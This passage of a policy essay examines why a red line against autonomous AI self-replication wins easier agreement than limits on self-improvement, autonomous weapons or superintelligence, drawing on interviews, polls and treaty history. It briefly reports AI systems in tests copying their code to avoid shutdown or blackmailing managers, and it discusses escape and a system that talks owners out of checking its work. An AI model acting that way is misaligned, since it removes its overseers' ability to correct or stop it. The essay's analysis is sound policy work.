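### Researchers interviewed in confidence

Anonymous interviews can show how much researchers disagree, which lists of signatories can't, because people who dislike a statement don't sign it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two were at non-profits. The interviewers found them through publications, workshops and personal recommendations. Only about one in seven of the 182 people invited took part, and those who did may have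 had unusually strong opinions.

The interviews were about AI systems that take over AI research and so help build their own successors. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named this as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they disagreed on whether red lines were a good response. Almost all favoured transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research.

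Field and colleagues defined a red line as a limit that should "trigger a big response" from developers or governments. This is closer to an alarm than a prohibition, and some participants might have judged a prohibition differently. An optional question, closer to the Beijing proposal, asked whether an international treaty to stop AI systems from copying or improving themselves autonomously would be good or bad, and what could go wrong. Field and colleagues report no separate tally of the answers. A tally would have been hard to interpret anyway, because some opponents of the treaty might have objected only to the part about improvement, which by then affected how companies worked.

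The paper charts opinions on red lines by type of employer but draws no conclusion from the pattern. Every criticism of red lines that it attributes to a particular participant comes from a current or former employee of a leading AI company or from a non-profit researcher, and none comes from an academic. Perhaps academics objected less, or the other quotations seemed better. Company researchers would also have to work under the restrictions, which gives them a reason for doubt that most academics lack.

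Researchers were divided over the danger itself. Those at companies regularly discussed runaway self-improvement at work, while academics were more sceptical that it would happen. A professor in China reported similar scepticism among Weibo users and said that Chinese AI companies mostly wanted to make money. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that Yao's alarm may not be typical of Chinese AI researchers.

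A forecaster at one of the non-profits raised the objection that matters most for replication, that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger, but nobody knows how to measure it. Scores on a test of research skill are easy to measure, but a ban on scoring above 80 per cent might allow a dangerous system that scores 79 and prohibit a harmless one that scores 81.

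Replication is about as concrete as a red line on AI behaviour can be, but it doesn't always match the risk. A small model that copied itself onto a second laptop without permission would cross the line and hurt nobody. The line might also miss a system that persuaded its owners to run it on more and more machines and to stop checking its work. This objection is weaker for replication than for self-improvement, where a test score is only a sign of danger. A working copy on an unsupervised machine is already part of the harm, because switching off the original no longer stops the system.

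Other participants worried about enforcement and timing. One company researcher expected verifying compliance to be "a nightmare", and another thought any threshold set now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. A former company researcher was more ambivalent, calling a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

These quotations are more reliable than the size of the split. The first author devised the categories alone, and the team used an AI model to sort participants' positions for the charts. The sample was also not random, and the authors do not claim a consensus among AI researchers.

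### Polls and press coverage

If the replication line succeeded because it is vivid, the public should support it more strongly than other restrictions. This is hard to test because no major poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked about self-copying AI separately.

The nearest substitute is an online survey of 2,344 British adults that YouGov carried out on 16 and 17 January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The sample was weighted to represent the population. ControlAI's summary, *2025 Poll Results* (2025), reports that 75 per cent supported prohibiting AIs that could "break out of their environment", 63 per cent those that could recursively improve themselves, and 60 per cent those that could become smarter than humans.

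Breaking out differs from replicating, since a system might escape without leaving a copy behind, but people probably picture the two similarly. The 12-point lead over self-improvement fits the idea that people respond to what they can imagine. It fits equally well with the explanation that a ban gives up little, because an escaped AI is no use to anybody, while some respondents may have hoped that a self-improving one would be useful. The 75 per cent figure is also not exceptional in this survey, in which 82 per cent wanted mandatory testing of advanced models, which is not a vivid subject, and 87 per cent wanted a safety regime for AI development.

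A technology writer at BGR, responding to the same poll, wanted laws to make AI safe but didn't "want anything banned". The writer still called support for a ban on AI that can escape "another good stance", apparently without thinking of it as a ban. TIME, which reported the results in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025), also titled the story "Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI". The editors chose to highlight superintelligence rather than escape, although fewer people had supported banning superintelligence.

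American polls have focused on other subjects. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that three-quarters of 2,000 adults surveyed wanted strong regulation of AI development. A Quinnipiac University poll (March 2026) highlighted concerns about work, politics, the military and data centres.

Popularity alone can't explain why governments find the red line on replication easier to accept, because the public is evidently willing to support red lines that military powers resist. In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation polled 1,202 American adults, and majorities of both Republicans and Democrats favoured an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons.

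Press coverage is weaker evidence, because it shows what journalists think will hold attention, not what readers fear. In a newspaper column on Russell's warnings, Koch wrote that AI systems in tests will try to "replicate their code" to avoid being switched off. The same sentence also lists blackmailing managers, killing humans and launching nuclear strikes. Replication is the mildest of these, and the only one that doesn't sound sinister until its motive is explained. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* described the Beijing list with autonomous replication first and left out weapons of mass destruction. But the scientists had also put replication first, so the order may not reflect the journalist's judgement.

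### The limits of self-report

Most of these people want red lines to succeed. Advocates have reason to describe a proposal as both urgent and easy to accept, so when Russell told the senators that states should be able to agree, he was partly encouraging them to try. Segerie's admission about the word "extinction" is more credible because it exposed the campaign to criticism from its own supporters.

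Officials are unlikely to say that their government welcomed a red line because it required no sacrifice, and few scientists would say so even in private. The absence of such statements is therefore no evidence against this explanation. Signers might not know their own reasons, either. Someone who fears what would happen if a rule were broken, and also finds the rule easy to follow, will naturally mention the fear when asked.

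Several important first-hand accounts are missing. The report that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" in Beijing comes from the meeting's organisers, and the people who declined to sign the Global Call have mostly not explained why. Field and colleagues promised anonymity, which would have made it easier to speak frankly, but they asked whether red lines were a good idea, not why other people had accepted them. It would be more revealing to ask the Beijing signers which of their five red lines they would have given up first to get a government to adopt the rest.

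## How replication compares with lines that failed to win agreement

Governments' treatment of other proposed limits partly answers that question. Six of these limits are useful to compare with replication: AI control of nuclear launch, help with biological or chemical weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons, self-improvement, and superintelligence.

| Proposed line | Clear to a layman | Restricts a current product or military programme | Vivid | Claimed by a state as a right | Agreement so far |
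|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Not openly | Scientists propose a ban; governments name a risk |
| AI control of nuclear launch | Yes | No | Yes | No | US and Chinese presidents affirmed human control in 2024 |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Treaties ban the weapons, whoever or whatever helps to make them |
| Autonomous cyberattacks | Partly | Yes | Partly | Not openly | UN talks on cyber security in general |
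| Lethal autonomous weapons | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large majorities at the UN, but no mandate for a treaty |
| Self-improvement | No | Yes | Partly | Indirectly | Scientists and campaigners propose limits |
| Superintelligence | Partly | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | Tens of thousands of signatures, no agreement between states |

These ratings are judgements, and those for vividness are the least certain because ControlAI's British poll covered only escape, self-improvement and superintelligence. "Indirectly" means that governments claim a right to compete for more powerful AI, but not a right to the specific thing the line forbids. Replication gets "hardly" rather than "no" because a ban on the ability to replicate would affect AI agents and open-weight models.

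Whether a red line restricts something that companies sell or armies use is a better predictor of agreement than how clear or vivid the line is. The nuclear line is the best example because governments have considered both a narrow and a wide version of it.

### Two versions of the nuclear line

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to the American statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). When a reporter asked how imminent the threat was, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, replied, "I don't believe there is an imminent risk of that," according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He defended the agreement by saying that governments had to start somewhere, with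 basic principles, and that it was a long-term danger in itself if two nuclear powers could agree on nothing in this area.

Sullivan came close to saying that the promise required no sacrifice, something officials seldom admit. The understanding is good evidence that both governments wanted an agreement, but it gives little reason to think either expected a machine to launch its missiles.

Even so, the agreement was not automatic. Sullivan noted that the two presidents had not reached it at their summit a year earlier, and a reporter reminded him that China had recently refused to join a similar text in Seoul. Sullivan also had no assurance that the next administration would keep to the agreement.

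A year later, the UN General Assembly adopted the wider version, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It covers the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, including the sensors, warning systems and data links that inform a launch decision. According to the United Nations press service, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems, including any that use AI.

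RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reported that France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. These are the nine countries generally thought to have nuclear weapons. The United States and China had accepted human control of a decision that neither planned to hand over, but neither would vote for human control across systems where armed forces are now introducing AI.

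What states would have to give up may not fully explain the vote. The resolution also looked forward to "the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a phrase that nuclear powers have their own reasons to dislike. The American government had also changed, and Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the vote as part of a broader American opposition to such resolutions.

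### Biological weapons and cyberattacks

Russell and his colleagues conceded that the line on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define. IDAIS would forbid AI systems to "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design such weapons. Filters strict enough to prevent this will annoy legitimate researchers, so the line does restrict a current product, though only in borderline cases.

The red line on AI help with biological and chemical weapons has still won wide acceptance. One reason is that most states gave up the weapons themselves long ago, and the Beijing scientists tied their wording to the biological and chemical weapons conventions. No government could openly defend a right to what the line forbids. The danger is also near. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, leading companies in 2025 rated the biological misuse risk of their newest models as medium to high. A red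 line can therefore win agreement despite vague wording, and this one was easy to agree on while also addressing a serious danger.

Cyberattacks are different because a red line would restrict skills that are in heavy demand. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a defensive project. An attacker would need to find the same flaws. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive AI operations.

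Both proposals for this line leave room for such work. The Beijing scientists set a threshold of "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", while the Global Call's organisers would ban only the "uncontrolled release" of dangerous cyber agents. An intelligence agency would say that its release was controlled. Governments have agreed to keep talking about cyber security in general at the UN, and even the United States was "pleased to join consensus" on that process, according to its *Explanation of vote*. But joining talks commits them to much less than a ban on autonomous attacks would.

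### Autonomous weapons

States have not banned lethal autonomous weapons, even though the case for a ban is clear and vivid. These weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, which takes less explaining than a machine that copies itself. In November 2025 a UN committee adopted a resolution on them by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In the University of Maryland poll, the American public also favoured a treaty.

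The effort stalled in Geneva on 21 November 2026, when the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decide by consensus, failed to authorise treaty negotiations. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient, and cited an earlier paper in which it had asked delegates to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

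According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties settled for two more years of expert work on an "instrument" and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

These states have something to lose. The director of Stop Killer Robots said after the conference that armies were already using the technology on the battlefield. According to the organisers of the Global Call, Anthropic had refused earlier in 2026 to remove restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. A government would have had little reason to object to the weapons restriction unless it wanted the freedom to use such weapons.

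On the day before the Geneva conference ended, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). He called the agreement "very important" (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that an officer switched the system on earlier that day. Because the wording was so vague, the US government could welcome the principle on Friday and still resist a treaty on Saturday.

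Despite the Geneva result, far more states have voted for action on autonomous weapons than the 27 that, with the European Union, named replication as a risk at Seoul. The rules in Geneva let a single state block agreement, whereas the Seoul statement went ahead without China. Replication may look agreeable partly because governments have discussed it in forums where states could decline to join rather than object.

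### Copying and improving part ways

When the Beijing scientists called for restrictions on AI copying and self-improvement in one sentence in March 2024, neither restriction interfered much with anyone's business. Until early 2025, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code the company added to its main codebase.

Anthropic reported that by May 2026 the figure was more than 80 per cent. Its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although the company warns that this overstates the gain in productivity. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that AI leads 26 per cent of its research and development work, and an OpenAI figure showing that the work done by AI agents per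 researcher rose elevenfold in five months.

One Anthropic experiment shows how much of the research AI agents can do. The company asked them to work on an open problem in safety research, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in computing costs, and designed every experiment themselves. People still chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

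None of this crosses the Beijing line, which forbids improvement only without explicit human approval and assistance. Engineers still set the goals and approve the changes. But a company moves faster by handing more of the steps to AI, and human approval is one of the slow steps. Anthropic describes human code review as a new bottleneck, and an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes as well. An engineer who approves eight times as much code has less time to check each line. The improvement half of the sentence therefore restricts where the leading developers are heading, even if it doesn't yet forbid what they do.

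Nothing comparable has happened with self-copying. A model that installed itself somewhere without permission would still cause its developer a security breach and bring no benefit.

People who don't build AI models still support limits on self-improvement, and some have become more insistent. On 24 September 2026 the two organisations behind the Global Call and a third issued *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 2026), which urged governments to limit "recursive self-improvement", the process in which each AI system builds a better successor. Four days later *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) gave the Future of Life Institute's response to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling the most advanced models, and called for immediate limits. In November 2026 the institute followed this with *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless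 race to recursive self-improvement*.

Developers attach conditions to slowing or pausing their work. Anthropic expects that it would do so if other leading developers did too, in a way that everyone could verify, because a developer that carried on while the others stopped could take the lead. A developer needs no such assurance before it gives up uncontrolled replication, because a rival whose models escaped would not gain a lead from it.

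The pressure is also political. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Trump saying "Whoever wins with AI wins" as he played down the need to slow development. Self-improvement offers a way to win that replication does not. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, likewise thought the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

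The companies and governments that stand to gain from self-improvement hesitate to accept a red line against it, while the line against replication has remained uncontroversial. Segerie thought self-improvement was the graver danger, so if agreement depended on danger alone, the line against it should have been at least as easy to accept. This contrast is the strongest evidence in the comparison that agreement also depends on what the parties would have to give up.

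The replication half is also clearer than the self-improvement half, however. It is fairly easy to tell whether a model has installed itself on another machine, but Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* has to start with how to distinguish such self-improvement from routine AI development. A developer could fear self-improvement and still refuse to sign a limit that might outlaw an automated bug fix. Vagueness didn't prevent agreement on biological weapons, so it probably isn't the main obstacle here, but it complicates the comparison.

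ABC News reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back development. If those decisions really delayed products, they are better evidence of fear than signatures against autonomous replication, and the line with less agreement would have the more convincing supporters.

### The price of a ban on superintelligence

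A ban on superintelligence would be the most demanding line. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes what an enforceable ban might require.

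The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about five times. Owners of more than 16 high-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The draft would also restrict some research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. They think these drawbacks are worth accepting but concede that the political will does not exist.

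The idea is easy to grasp and frightening, and most respondents in the British poll supported a ban. But nobody can say where the line falls, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues therefore set their limits low, which makes the limits even more expensive.

Trump and Xi did agree in September 2026 to measures that required much less of them. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The White House also announced that the two governments would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Campaigners use that term for what they want to prohibit, but it is now the preferred term of one of the two presidents, who wants to win the race to develop the technology.

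### Whether any state wants replication

The replication line has an uncertain advantage over the line on autonomous weapons. No state seems to want what the replication line forbids, but states have already used software that copies itself. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, spread from machine to machine and damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have not officially acknowledged it. In 2017 the NotPetya worm spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and the American and British governments blamed Russia's military.

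Neither worm was an AI system, but a military might want one that was, because an AI agent could work out for itself how to get past an unexpected defence. An ordinary worm follows instructions written in advance, and its programmers can't send it new ones if it reaches a network with no internet connection.

Militaries have practical reasons to hesitate before using self-replicating AI as a weapon. A capable model needs powerful processors, which most target networks lack. Every copy on an enemy computer would give the enemy a chance to capture the model's weights. NotPetya showed that self-spreading software can travel far beyond its target even when it can't make plans. These objections may weaken as smaller models improve.

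The half-dozen engineers whom Goldstein mentions are evidence of official interest in AI for offensive cyber operations, but not of interest in AI that replicates. Official texts on replication don't settle whether governments want such AI either. Governments at Seoul and standards experts in Beijing named replication as a danger, but a government can want a weapon it considers dangerous, as nuclear arsenals show. The European Union's AI Act, whose recital mentions models that copy themselves, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. That exemption covers all military AI, so it neither reserves a right to self-replicating systems nor gives one up.

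The Shenzhen agreement might count as a partial disclaimer. Its rule that humans are always involved in military decisions would be hard to reconcile with an AI weapon that chose its own next target. The two would be easier to reconcile if an officer had authorised the whole operation beforehand, and without an explanation of how the agreement works, it can still be read as allowing that.

The replication line has the same loophole. Under the Global Call's wording, a general who orders the release of a self-spreading agent has given explicit human authorisation. The Beijing scientists' stricter phrase, "approval and assistance", would be harder to satisfy, since such a weapon is meant to spread without help. Their separate line on cyberattacks might also forbid its release. But a state could endorse the looser wording and keep the option of using such a weapon without having to claim a right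 to it in public.

The fact that no government has openly claimed a use for autonomous replication is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Governments rarely discuss their cyber weapons, and they have little reason to object to a prohibition that allows replication when their own commander approves it. The proposed rules on autonomous weapons would also restrict what commanders could approve, and military powers objected to them.

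### Seven cases and sixteen combinations

The four features, each either present or absent, can combine in sixteen ways, but the table has only seven cases, and several of those look much alike. The lines that restrict a military programme are mostly the same ones that affect something states claim a right to, so the table can't show which of the two features makes agreement harder. It is also easier to judge a line burdensome once governments have rejected it, and somebody who rated the lines in 2023, before most of these decisions, might have filled in the table differently.

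The entries in the last column are not directly comparable because they include a sentence from two presidents, a committee vote, old treaties and a list of signatures. Far more states have supported a line on autonomous weapons than one on replication. The bans on biological and chemical weapons have the strongest legal standing, but diplomats agreed on them decades before anyone worried that chatbots might give advice about such weapons.

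The table has no column for danger because experts disagree too much about it. A machine that could launch nuclear missiles and a model that could help make a plague would both be terrible, and few people would lose anything if they were banned. Either the danger or the small loss could therefore explain why those two lines won agreement. Comparing lines within a single subject is more useful, because the danger varies less while the loss from a ban changes. Even these comparisons are imperfect, since the nuclear votes took place under different American presidents and "improve" was always a vaguer word than "copy".

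## What treaty theory and history say about easy agreements

Proposed limits on AI are few and recent, but states have made promises about other dangerous technologies for well over a century. Political scientists have long argued about what it means when states keep such promises.

### Why a well-kept treaty may have asked for little

In the early 1990s, a group of scholars concluded from the record that states mostly did what their treaties required, although hardly anyone punished those that didn't. Most breaches seemed to come from vague wording, weak administration or events outside a government's control, so they thought future treaties could rely on persuasion, technical help and openness.

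*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that high compliance with treaties doesn't show that enforcement is unimportant. It describes an imaginary school board member who wants to cut music budgets. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But an orchestra that can't rehearse will choose easier music. States also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

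A treaty's compliance record should be judged against how difficult the treaty is to keep. Downs and colleagues propose measuring that difficulty by the treaty's depth, the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that forbids something nobody was going to do has no depth, and states will keep it perfectly.

Nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so researchers have to estimate its depth from the situation at signing or from the trend in the years before. Some famous arms agreements look shallow by these measures. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. The second, in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, close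 to what both sides had planned.

The two measures give different answers for replication. Judged by the situation in March 2024, when AI agents were far from being able to sustain themselves, the Beijing line had almost no depth. Judged by the trend, it had some, because models were improving and developers would eventually have to hold back or modify one that could install itself. An agreement can therefore become deeper in the years after people sign it, even if its wording stays the same.

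Downs and colleagues use a simple model of trade to show why deep agreements need enforcement. Two countries charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. Each would do best by secretly keeping its tariffs while the other cut its own. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Each is deterred from cheating by the threat that the other will go back to high tariffs for a while. In the model, a threat of two periods of high tariffs is enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, but even a threat never to cooperate again can't protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

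A developer gains nothing when its own model escapes, so a ban on escapes needs little enforcement. But developers are tempted to skip expensive safeguards, or to release the weights of a capable model before a competitor does. An agreement that covered those decisions would be deeper and need inspectors and penalties.

Some treaties don't fit the theory. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles, and a later treaty cut the warheads it covered by about 40 per cent. Neither treaty had strong provisions for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so these treaties may have demanded less than they seemed to. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because one can almost always find a reason to call a deep treaty shallow.

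An agreement's depth also has no fixed relation to the danger it addresses. A developer terrified of its models escaping would guard them even without a treaty, so its promise to guard them would be shallow.

### What a signature is worth

When a party gives up little by signing a promise, its signature is weak evidence that it fears the danger, and even weaker evidence that the danger is real. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a danger is real, or odds of 1 to 4, and a party then signs a promise to avoid it. The observer should multiply those odds by the probability that the party would sign if the danger were real, divided by the probability that it would sign if the danger were not real.

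Suppose an observer puts the chance that the danger is real at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. If a promise requires no sacrifice, a party might sign it with probability 0.9 whether or not the danger is real, so a signature leaves the estimate unchanged. If the promise requires a sacrifice, the party might sign with probability 0.5 when the danger is real and 0.05 when it isn't. A signature is then ten times as likely if the danger is real, which raises the odds to 10 to 4 and the estimate to about 71 per cent. A refusal would lower the estimate only to about 12 per cent, because even a party that knew of the danger might have been unwilling to make the sacrifice.

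The tenfold increase depends on signers knowing something about the danger. Suppose they judge it correctly only 70 per cent of the time, and that they sign with probability 0.5 if they believe in the danger and 0.05 if they don't. The chance of a signature is then 0.365 if the danger is real and 0.185 if it isn't, so the ratio falls from ten to about two. If the signers' beliefs were unrelated to the facts, the ratio would be one, however much they gave up by signing.

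The example also holds only if the observer knows what the party gives up by making the promise, and the party has no hidden reason to sign, such as prestige or a seat at later negotiations. With several signers, the observer can multiply their ratios together only if they decided independently. Two independent signatures on the burdensome promise would raise the odds a hundredfold, but a second signer who just followed the first would add nothing. Supporters of the replication line overlap too much to count as independent.

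The Beijing signers included some of the world's leading AI researchers, whose beliefs about AI should be more accurate than most people's. But their promise required little of them, so outsiders learn more from the arguments and experiments that persuaded them than from their signatures.

### Why all-or-nothing limits are easier to settle on

States resist some limits because those limits demand too much of them, but this doesn't explain why they choose one undemanding limit over another. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that in most negotiations each side would accept a range of outcomes rather than have no agreement, and each knows this about the other. Neither has a good reason to stand firm at a particular point unless both can see something special about it. A negotiator who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can hold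 firm there because an even split stands out, but one who comes down to 49 looks ready to concede more.

Schelling's best-known example is poison gas, which the opposing armies of the Second World War did not use against each other in Europe. "No gas" was simple enough for enemies to settle on with hardly any discussion, while "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. He made the same argument about nuclear weapons in a later book, *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes at length. If a government used one on a particularly important bridge, it would soon find a second target almost as compelling.

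Schelling thought that people could settle on an outcome simply because it was conspicuous, whether or not it was fair. A ban on self-copying is clear because it is all or nothing, whereas a limit on an AI system's research skill needs a numerical threshold that somebody will want to raise. If Schelling was right, this clarity helps explain why people chose the replication line, but it doesn't imply that replication is more dangerous than the things they left out.

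The approval clause makes the line somewhat less simple, because it allows some copying. Armies on opposite banks of a river can both see the boundary between them, but approved and unapproved copies look exactly the same from outside a data centre, so the line is easier to agree on than to police.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, found a similar pattern in attempts to restrict weapons from antiquity to the present. Complete bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers have largely held. Rules that let submarines and bombers attack some targets but not others collapsed in wartime. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions read like complete bans, but their drafters put the exceptions into the definitions of the weapons.

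In their account, a limit's success depends on how much states want it and whether it is workable. States weigh a weapon's military value against its horror, and military value matters most. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, yet the states that own them have kept them because nothing else gives the same advantage. This is strong evidence that the severity of a danger does not decide what states will ban. Usefulness isn't always decisive either, since most states do without gas even though forcing an enemy to fight in masks is a real advantage.

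A limit is workable if it is clear, if states can comply with it and check on one another, and if only a few of them have to agree. Replication is not a weapon, but these criteria apply to it fairly well. States have little reason to oppose the limit, but it is less clear that the limit is workable, since developers can't yet prove that their models comply and open-weight models are available in almost every country. Scharre and Lamberth add that outsiders can't see what software does, and that a state could change it as soon as inspectors left.

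Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed for checking such agreements need years of research. Monitoring every running copy of a model is especially hard. They suggest using strong security to keep its weights from leaving a data centre, and watching that data centre closely.

Scharre and Lamberth think that fear of an enemy's response restrains armies more than law does. Fear of retaliation wouldn't help much to enforce a red line on replication, because no government could credibly threaten to let its own models escape in response. The red line has to rely on each party's own interest in keeping control of its models.

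### Five agreements that looked cheap

Five past agreements show what can become of promises that seemed to ask for little.

| Agreement | Cost at signing | Verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental warfare, 1977 | Almost none | Complaints to the UN Security Council | No formal complaint |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Small, though two weapons were near production | None | No known widespread use |
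| Biological weapons, 1972 | Small for the United States, large for the Soviet Union if it complied | Complaints to the UN Security Council | A secret Soviet programme |
| Human cloning, 2005 | None for most states, valuable research for some | None | A non-binding text that split the UN |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Modest at first | National reports and measurements of the air | Repeated tightening and a near-complete phase-out |

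The convention on environmental warfare forbids states from using nature as a weapon, for example by steering a hurricane, if the effects would be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The United States had seeded clouds over South-East Asia to wash out enemy supply routes, with doubtful results, but it had stopped in 1972. No army gave up anything it relied on. Parties can take a suspected breach to the Security Council, but none has formally done so. Downs and colleagues warn about spotless records like this one, which is easy to keep because nobody knows how to steer a hurricane. Even so, fewer than half of the world's states have joined.

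Blinding lasers are a better test because some governments had something to lose. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring the use of lasers against people illegal. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), an account by a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports that a few interested states objected and most of the others paid no attention because they took such weapons for science fiction. These indifferent states would have given up nothing under a ban, but they saw no reason to act. Their indifference faded in 1995, when a Chinese company advertised a portable laser that could injure the eyes and the US Army prepared to buy one mounted on a rifle.

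At the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, the United States was the only government to oppose a protocol outright. By some estimates it had spent more than $400 million on such weapons without fully fielding any, and Human Rights Watch judged their military value very limited in *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). On 31 August the government approved a contract for 50 prototypes of the rifle-mounted laser. The next day the Defense Secretary announced support for a ban on lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. To Human Rights Watch, this wording seemed meant to let every existing American programme continue, since the army described its laser as a weapon against optical equipment.

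States adopted the protocol that October with similar wording. It bans lasers designed to blind the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses (ICRC), but lasers that cause only temporary flash blindness remain lawful (RSIS, 2018). Although the protocol has no inspections, Scharre and Lamberth consider it a remarkable success, partly because it was narrow enough to leave armies other ways of using lasers. The Red Cross called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that armies had not yet deployed (Acronym Institute, *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force*, 1998).

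The same conference also tried to strengthen the rules on landmines but did not finish, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Armies already owned huge numbers of landmines. The same diplomats found it easier to agree on the limit that required armies to give up less, though the rules on mines were also longer and more technical, which may explain part of the difference.

Governments don't always support a ban that demands little of them, as the years of indifference before 1995 show. They may ignore it because they don't care about it, so whoever puts one on the agenda probably has some real concern. This suggests that the scientists who first promoted the replication line were really concerned, but it is much weaker evidence about those who joined once the line was familiar.

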